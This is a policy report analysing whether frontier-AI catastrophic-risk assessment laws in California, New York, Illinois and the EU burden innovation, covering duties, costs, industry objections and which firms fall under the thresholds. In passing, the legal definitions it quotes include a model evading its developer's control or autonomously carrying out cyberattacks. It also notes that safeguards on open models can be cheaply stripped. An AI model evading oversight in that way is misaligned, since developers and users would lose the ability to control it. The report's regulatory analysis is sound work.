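# Whether catastrophic-risk assessment requirements burden AI innovation and competition

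## What do the laws require, and what would count as a meaningful burden?

Catastrophic-risk assessment requirements legally oblige developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to examine whether their models could help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to publish or report what they find. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws in 2025 and 2026, and the European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act. Industry groups argue that the requirements slow development and burden smaller firms most. Supporters answer that the requirements apply only to a few rich companies and cost them little.

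The dispute often conflates how large the burden is with whether the safety gained is worth it. A real burden can be justified, and even a rule that imposes almost no burden can be bad if it achieves nothing. But deciding whether the safety is worth the burden requires a rough idea of the burden's size, so that has to be estimated first.

### Which models and which harms

The laws apply to frontier models, which the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total, called training compute and measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. New York and Illinois use the same definition, and all three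 states reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's compute threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the three state laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

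- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes falls in share prices and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes bias, job losses and copyright, which take up much of the wider debate about AI regulation. The EU's category, "systemic risk", is broader, and its reporting rules for serious incidents extend to serious harm to one person's mental health and to breaches of fundamental rights.

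### How an assessment works

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the fullest official description of risk-assessment work. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. A developer preparing a new model might want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The developer first names the harm, then lists the ways the model could contribute to it and writes scenarios, such as one where a person with basic laboratory training uses the model to get past the steps where amateurs usually fail. It then tests the model for the capability each scenario depends on. The Code's examples of tests include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (in which specialists attack the model to draw out dangerous behaviour) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without the model.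 The developer compares the results with capability tiers it has defined itself, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate".

Next, the developer judges whether its safeguards hold when people try to break them. These might be filters on the training data, monitors on the model's inputs and outputs, training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or access for vetted users only. The developer also has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do.

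Under the Code, the developer then goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable by its own stated criteria. Otherwise, it withholds or restricts the model, strengthens the safeguards and runs the assessment again. It documents the reasoning in a Model Report and gives the report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

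The state laws follow the same sequence in far fewer words and leave most of its content to the developer. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it approaches capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation and the decision to deploy, but it doesn't list tests the developer must run. The duty to assess is therefore indirect, and much of the cost of complying in the United States depends on how demanding a framework the developer writes. The Code sets a higher minimum by calling for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art".

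All four sets of rules apply to models that a developer uses internally as well as to models it releases. The states require a summary of any assessment of internal use every three months, unless the developer arranges another schedule.

### The four sets of duties

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed a first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois came third with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists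 no House amendments to the Senate's text. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

The table gives the duties of large frontier developers in the three states, and of developers that have signed the EU Code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public; yearly review | Public, "in detail"; yearly review | Public; yearly review | State of the art; unredacted copy to the AI Office; yearly review |
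| Assessment | By the developer's own framework | Same | Same | Full process before market release, with state-of-the-art tests |
| Report | Public report by the time of release; internal-use summaries every three months | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Model Report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
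| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

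The last two entries for the EU come from Articles 101 and 113 of the AI Act, because a voluntary code cannot carry a fine. A developer that does not sign the code must still meet the Act's duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of them: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The main benefits of signing are a lighter administrative load and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way.

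Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, but does not certify that the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Most of the Illinois act applies from 2027, and the framework and audit provisions apply a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

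A developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has much less to do. Under SB 53, its release report must contain seven items, including a contact mechanism, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework or a published risk assessment, and the act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

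### Disclosure, not approval

All four laws are disclosure regimes, under which a firm must assess and report its risks but can decide to release without an authority's permission. In an approval regime, such as the one for new medicines, the firm has to wait until an authority agrees. This difference greatly affects cost, because an approval regime adds the regulator's review time to the firm's own work, and the firm cannot control how long the review takes.

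New York and Illinois come closest to requiring prior approval for frontier models. In both states, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the agency's running costs. Under the RAISE Act, the statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. This is a registration requirement and does not depend on how dangerous the model might be.

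In the EU, a developer must settle its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and must give the AI Office a copy within five business days of settling it. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The Model Report can arrive up to 15 business days after release if the developer has given the AI Office an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and the office believes it is acting in good faith.

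The rules can still stop a release in some circumstances. Signatories of the Code have committed not to proceed with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. The state laws have no such clause, but a large developer whose framework rules out deploying a model above some capability threshold would break the law by deploying it anyway. New York's original bill would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes, but the rewritten act dropped the ban. California had also moved toward lighter rules. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

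### Five kinds of cost

People who say that these laws are expensive, or cheap, are often talking about different expenses. It helps to separate five.

Paperwork means writing, filing and updating documents. Some of it comes from the duty to assess, since someone has to write up the results. The rest comes from related duties to register, to notify staff of whistleblower rights in California and Illinois, and to report incidents. The EU's rules call for an initial incident report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In the states, a developer can meet the reporting duty without writing a separate document by putting the required information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

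Testing is the cost most clearly tied to the duty to assess. It covers staff to design and run evaluations, computing time, and outside specialists. The state laws set no minimum for any of these.

Safeguards cost money to build and can make a product less useful, for instance when a filter meant for weapons questions also blocks legitimate biology questions. They follow from a duty to reduce risk, which is separate from a duty to assess it. The Code contains both duties, while the states impose the second only through the developer's own framework. An estimate that attributes the full cost of a developer's safeguards to an assessment law therefore overstates that law's cost, although an assessment may well convince the developer that it needs them.

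A requirement delays a release when the release has to wait for an assessment, a safeguard or a document. The state laws contain no waiting period, and the public report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Any delay therefore depends on how long the work takes and whether developers can do it alongside other preparations.

Legal exposure is the risk of penalties plus the cost of lawyers hired to reduce that risk. It comes more from the enforcement provisions, the ban on misleading statements and the incident deadlines than from the assessment itself. The maximum state penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, though several violations could add up. The EU's 3 per cent is much higher. Exposure also includes the risk that a published report reveals secrets to rivals. The state laws let developers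 redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions. The laws also exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests.

For all five, the relevant cost is incremental, meaning what a rule makes a firm spend beyond what it would have spent anyway. A company that already tests its models for biological risk has no new testing costs when a law requires those same tests. The California and New York acts both include a legislative finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. If that is right, the state laws add little to those companies' costs, though legislatures have an interest in describing their own bills as modest. The incremental cost is probably larger in Europe, since CSET judges that the Code goes "far beyond current industry practices". A law can also burden a developer without adding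 to its current spending, by preventing it from cutting its testing when competition tightens.

### Three yardsticks

Whether a burden is meaningful depends on how it affects innovation and competition, and three measures cover most of the two sides' claims.

One measure of burden is the incremental cost as a share of the developer's research and development spending, including computing. This is a better base than revenue because the complaint is that compliance takes money away from research. An extra $10 million a year is 0.2 per cent of a $5 billion research budget and 10 per cent of a $100 million one. There is no agreed line between a trivial share and a meaningful one. A cost below about 1 per cent would probably be smaller than the ordinary variation in a research budget, while at 5 per cent or more a developer would have to start cutting other work.

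Another measure of burden is how many days the requirements delay a model's release. Three weeks of testing adds no delay if it runs while engineers are still finishing the product, but a two-day sign-off at the end adds two days. A delay of a few days would seldom change a developer's position against its rivals. A month's delay could, in a market where the leading companies release new models several times a year.

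The last measure is the change in the number of firms able to compete in building frontier models. It is the hardest to observe because it includes companies that never enter the market or that keep their models just under a threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Small changes also matter most here, because there are few firms. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, and in a field of that size, losing one firm would remove 7 to 20 per cent of the competitors.

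A rule can be a small burden by one of these three measures and a large one by another. It might cost the largest developers a small fraction of 1 per cent of their research budgets, delay none of their models, and still deter a newcomer that would have to hire its first evaluation team before it had much to sell. An industry-wide average would not show that deterrent effect.

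## What do the opponents of these requirements claim?

Opponents worked out most of their case in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill was much stricter than SB 53, so some of the objections to it do not apply to the laws now in force. Companies and trade groups kept making the objections that still apply.

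### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It had no revenue threshold.

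Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct, or similarly grave harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year, send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

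SB 1047 went beyond disclosure by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barring them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Developers needed no permit, but a court could later find that they had misjudged the risk. Under the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

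### Start-ups and the thresholds

On 2 August 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a letter with seven objections to the bill. The first was that the bill would apply to start-ups. The firm wrote that even early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. It added that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many small companies.

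The claim about modification does not match the bill's text. The bill placed its duties on a "developer", defined as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that Andreessen Horowitz had misread this definition. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the clause it quoted set a threshold for compute but not for cost. The final bill added the $10 million minimum.

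One opponent's evidence on training costs was weak. It cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million from investors, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. The argument about growth is better, although the threshold, which rose with inflation, would have excluded models that became cheap to train.

Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, organised a letter against the bill that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Even a start-up that would never train a covered model could have reason to sign. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that businesses built on someone else's model could suddenly lose access to it if the attorney general had it shut down. A size threshold would not remove this indirect burden.

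### Prison, guarantees and missing standards

Y Combinator's most widely repeated claim was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse of their models. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false" because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making a wrong prediction. Brookings agreed with him, but the legislature still replaced the perjury provision with civil liability.

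Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. It accepted that perjury must be wilful, but said officers would have to swear to risk estimates that nobody could make precisely. Lawyers would therefore advise them to list every conceivable danger, which would raise costs and make the certificates less informative. This could happen under any law that punishes misleading statements about risk, even one without a perjury penalty.

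Other critics said that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. The bill, as it stood in early August, required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The final version required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied in negligence cases for centuries. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" when it asked Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacked a duty to affirm that a model had no "hazardous capability" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, but that phrase does not appear in the final text.

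Meta had a more solid complaint. Rob Sherman, one of its vice presidents, wrote in June 2024 that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill would require, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill required a testing procedure but named no tests, and the state had until January 2027 to issue guidance. Until then, developers and auditors would have had to decide for themselves what counted as reasonable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had the opposite worry. In KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he recalled fearing that "all these precise tests" would soon be out of date. The final text contained no precise tests, so Meta's reading was more accurate on this point.

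Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener said anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between software companies and their users usually block such claims. But the court ruling it cited concerned purely economic losses, whereas the bill was mainly about deaths and physical damage, often to people who had no contract with the developer.

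### Open-weight models

Meta releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In a letter described in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent. He said the market could then narrow to a handful of models. Y Combinator said that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source development, since developers cannot shut down copies running on other people's computers.

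Wiener answered that the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz found that the bill's wording applied this limit to copies and modified versions but not to the original model. Brookings called the text ambiguous on this point, and the final amendments extended the limit to the original model. The objection therefore had a basis when the firm made it but did not apply to the bill that Newsom received.

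The duty of reasonable care was a bigger problem for open-weight developers. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that publishing a dangerous model with such easily removed safeguards was careless. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open software and models, shared the bill's aims but asked for changes to protect the open-source community.

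### Leaving California

Y Combinator also claimed that the bill would not cover companies outside California, which would give developers a reason to move. Wiener replied that it covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such rule, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The final bill still had no clause about doing business in California, so Wiener's answer depended on how he expected courts to read it.

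A company can also stay where it is and keep its products out of the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to Apple and Meta, which announced in summer 2024 that they would withhold some AI products from the EU. OpenAI (2024) endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might "simply not release models in California".

Most of OpenAI's letter concerned which government should act. OpenAI argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers away. Wiener said that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, because the letter mentions the safety protocols and the proposed oversight board only to argue that such matters should be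 left to federal agencies. Google also opposed the bill. Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI all predicted that regulating how companies develop models, instead of the harm people do with them, would hamper innovation.

### Missing figures and a sponsor's error

NetChoice (2024), another trade group, warned Newsom of "burdensome compliance costs". Andreessen Horowitz said these might fall unevenly because big companies have their own lawyers, while start-ups must pay outside counsel. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Chamber of Progress all gave reasons to expect a burden, but none estimated the cost in dollars or the delay in days, so they did not show that it would be large.

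The bill's sponsor, Wiener, also described it inaccurately when he told the two investment firms in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to Brookings, the bill at that stage also allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm, and the legislature later narrowed this at Anthropic's request. Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the attorney general could now sue only once harm was imminent or had happened. In the final text, that condition applied to civil penalties but not to injunctions, so a developer could still have faced a court order before anyone was hurt.

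### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected to the bill on different grounds from the industry's main arguments. He criticised it for selecting models by their cost and computing power rather than by the danger they posed. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

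Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence that the bill would have been expensive. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but not the cost to start-ups. His reasoning could lead to wider regulation, since a law based on risk instead of size might reach small companies that SB 1047 did not cover. He also agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

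### SB 53 and the fear of what comes next

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended what a California State Senate press release called a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach and dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The legislature softened the bill further before passing it. According to the California State Assembly, amendments added the lighter duties for developers below the revenue threshold, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and protected statements developers made reasonably and in good faith.

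These changes addressed many of the earlier objections, and opponents began objecting to what the law might become. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw SB 53 as the first step towards heavier rules. In a letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires a review of a project's environmental effects, and Albergotti describes how this seemingly simple requirement led to long court battles. The comparison implies that a duty to assess can start cheap and become expensive once other people can challenge each assessment in court.

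Lehane's (2025) letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, was milder than that phrase suggests. It did not mention SB 53, and the warning came straight after a request to exempt smaller developers. Its main proposal was that California should treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was objecting to doing similar work twice, not claiming that the work is too burdensome to do once.

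Chamber of Progress attacked SB 1047 for making developers responsible for harm done by their users. A year later it opposed SB 53 as well, and one of its analysts wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". A legislature would find it hard to satisfy both complaints, since a safety law generally has to penalize either a failure to take precautions or the harm itself.

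Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 after the final amendments, telling Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright, arguing that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, exempt smaller companies, and stop competitors from cutting back on safety to gain an advantage (Anthropic, 2025). The California and New York legislatures found much the same about current practice, but Anthropic has an interest in seeing its rivals held to rules it already follows.

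### What companies have signed and supported

In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in full. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts of the code and the AI Act would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the AI Act required.

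xAI accepted the part of the Code that resembles the American laws and rejected the rest, while Meta objected to the Code as a whole. This suggests that most of the big American developers found the assessment duties tolerable. But companies may have signed even if the duties were expensive to meet, since refusing would not have exempted them from the AI Act.

OpenAI's position has changed most. In April 2026 it backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In August it publicly supported SB 53 and asked California to add rules to it, according to Fortune (2026). In September, in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, it called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four more California bills, including one to create a system of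 independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors.

These positions are compatible if OpenAI minds open-ended liability more than testing and disclosure. Critics suspect that large companies welcome rules that hold back smaller rivals. Whatever the motive, a company that asks for more safety rules evidently does not expect them to cripple it, but its request is little evidence of how the rules would affect companies with a hundredth of its revenue.

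### Five claims that evidence can test

Without the parts that applied only to SB 1047, the opponents' case comes down to five claims about what assessment requirements do.

Opponents claim that the required assessments are costly. The best argument for this concerns staff more than paperwork. Few specialists can test a model for biological or cyber risks, and while they do legally required work they are not available for other research. If a law led developers to increase their budgets or staff, that would support the claim, especially for developers that had done little testing before. Wiener replied that the large developers had already promised to do this testing. Evidence that they did it at the same scale before any law required it would count against the claim.

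Opponents claim that the requirements delay releases. This claim is strongest where an assessment can begin only once the model is finished. Evidence that finished models went unreleased while developers completed a required test or report would support it, as would a longer gap between the end of training and release after the laws took effect. Evidence that developers did the required testing alongside other work, or would have waited anyway for their own safety reasons, would count against it.

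Opponents claim that the burden falls on start-ups. Even if the laws cover few start-ups today, this claim would hold if a growing company faced a large fixed cost just as it became able to compete with the leaders, or if large developers passed their obligations on to small customers through contracts. Bunching, where companies keep their models or revenue just below a threshold, would be one sign of such a burden. Start-ups growing past the thresholds without slowing down or changing their plans would be evidence against it.

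Opponents claim that the rules discourage open-weight release. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, so its assessment has to allow for changes that other people might make years later. A cautious legal department may prefer to keep the model closed. The claim would be stronger if developers stopped publishing their largest models, cited the law as the reason, and kept publishing models below the threshold, and weaker if covered developers continued to publish their largest models. A switch to closed models for commercial reasons would not be evidence either way.

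Opponents claim that these requirements push AI development elsewhere. Companies rarely need to move their headquarters to do this, because they can open new laboratories in other places or withhold products from a state or country. Testing the claim means comparing where companies hire, build and release products with what they would have done without the law. Two companies' 2024 announcements that they would withhold products from the EU are weak support. Apple cited the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms, and both companies made their announcements more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer withheld a model from California or the EU specifically because of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

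## Which firms would a frontier-size threshold capture?

At the end of 2026, five American developers were almost certainly subject to all the duties in California's SB 53: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were too if they had trained even one model above the compute threshold. A start-up with no more than $500 million in revenue had light duties at most, unless a bigger company controlled it. SB 53's current scope therefore gives little support to the claim that the rules burden start-ups. That could change, because more models pass a fixed threshold every year and because a bill introduced in December 2026 would measure a company's size differently.

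### What each measure stands in for

Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and are busy 40 per cent of the time, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and reach 10^26 in about 29. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute. The research group Epoch AI keeps the main public database, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch uses a developer's own figure where there is one and otherwise relies on evidence such as the hardware and training time.

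No research finding marks 10^26 training operations as the point where models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most supporters of SB 1047 treated that threshold as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. They argue that the threshold's link to capability weakened within weeks of the veto, as companies turned to models such as OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Such models do better with more computing time per question, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

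Compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs that engineers restart from an earlier point, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Two states with the same threshold could count compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not the other.

California's expert working group concluded that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The EU uses it roughly that way. Its regulator can also consider a model's size, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can flag models that fall below the compute threshold.

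The second test in SB 1047, training cost, is a proxy for a developer's resources. Legislators added the $100 million minimum because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models above 10^26 operations. The California State Assembly then cited the minimum as a reason the bill's requirements were "not onerous". The 29-day run above takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and less than $100 million at $1.40. That drop in rental prices would have exempted the developer from the bill without making its model any safer.

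Revenue is a proxy for the ability to pay for compliance. It is easy to check for a listed company, but it is a poor measure of how much AI work the company does. A retailer with a small research team can have enormous revenue, while an AI laboratory funded by investors can have none. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which can lag well behind a fast-growing firm's current revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025.

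Yearly research spending comes closer to showing which companies are trying to build the most advanced models and can afford to. A spending threshold would capture the rich laboratory with nothing to sell and leave out the retailer. But spending is hard to measure, because a company has to decide which salaries and computing bills count as frontier research, and private companies rarely publish the result. Outside estimates exist for only a few developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing that five of them use for research, training and serving customers.

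### SB 53's two tiers

SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to use more than 10^26 operations. It then has the light duties, mainly a short release report and incident reports. The full duties, such as a safety framework, apply if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

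The light tier requires very little of a laboratory that releases no models. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the release report is due when a developer makes a model available to a third party. A well-funded start-up could therefore build a very capable model, use it only internally and not have to file any routine reports with the state, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

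Few companies are likely to be in the light tier at any time. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, one 10^26 training run costs more than a quarter of the tier's revenue limit. A company that spends that much is probably growing fast on investors' money, and will either exceed the limit soon or run out of cash.

### Why the revenue line rose to $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to any developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue, and the attorney general could later revise that definition. The Assembly's privacy committee then proposed adding a test of $100 million in annual revenue. The committee explained in its July analysis that it did so because the working group had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover, and because it wanted to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". The committee took the $100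 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had just published.

By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. A second analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but contains no evidence that companies earning between $100 million and $500 million would struggle to comply. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The threshold was a political compromise, so it is not evidence of how much revenue a company needs to afford compliance.

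The September changes extended the bill to developers with less revenue but removed some models from it. Under the July proposal, a developer with a very large model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, while the final law gives it the lighter ones. The July version would have required a covered developer to report on every general-purpose model it released. The final law excludes models below the compute threshold, including those made by the biggest companies.

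The legislature also took away the attorney general's power to revise the definitions. California's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and only the legislature can make them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California still faces in carrying out the law.

### Which companies are covered

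The best public evidence on compute has large gaps. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest reported figure, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, and the top seven models with figures all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Each of these seven is almost certainly above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, because forecasts put well over seven models above that level by then.

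Anthropic's compute has to be inferred, but at least one of its models has probably passed the threshold. The company competes directly with OpenAI, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a frontier model developer when it backed SB 53. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok-3 had crossed the threshold by February 2025.

The table applies SB 53's tests. "Covered" means the full duties and "lightly covered" means the duties that come with compute alone.

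| Company | Training compute | Revenue | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra (Our World in Data) | $13 billion a year in August 2025, over $40 billion a year later (You and Bye) | Covered |
| Anthropic | Not known, very probably above 10^26 | $1 billion a year rising to $9 billion during 2025 (You and Bye) | Covered, by inference |
| Google | In the top seven (Our World in Data) | Over $100 billion (company accounts) | Covered |
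| Meta | In the top seven (Our World in Data) | Over $100 billion (company accounts) | Covered |
| xAI/SpaceX | Above 10^26 for Grok-3 (Epoch AI) | Several billion dollars, counting SpaceX | Covered |
| Microsoft | Not known | Over $100 billion (company accounts) | Unknown; covered if one model is above the line |
| Amazon | Not known | Over $100 billion (company accounts) | Unknown; covered if one model is above the line |
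| Mistral | Not known | Not known | Unknown |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Not known | Far above $500 million | Unknown; covered if one model is above the line |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not known | Not known | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Not known | Little in 2025 | Unknown; lightly covered at most |
| Inflection AI | Between 10^25 and 10^26 for Inflection-2 (Epoch AI) | Not known | Not covered on the strength of that model |

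The only uncertainty about Microsoft and Amazon is whether they use enough compute to meet the threshold. All the requirements would apply to either company from the day it began a large enough training run, and both could easily afford to comply.

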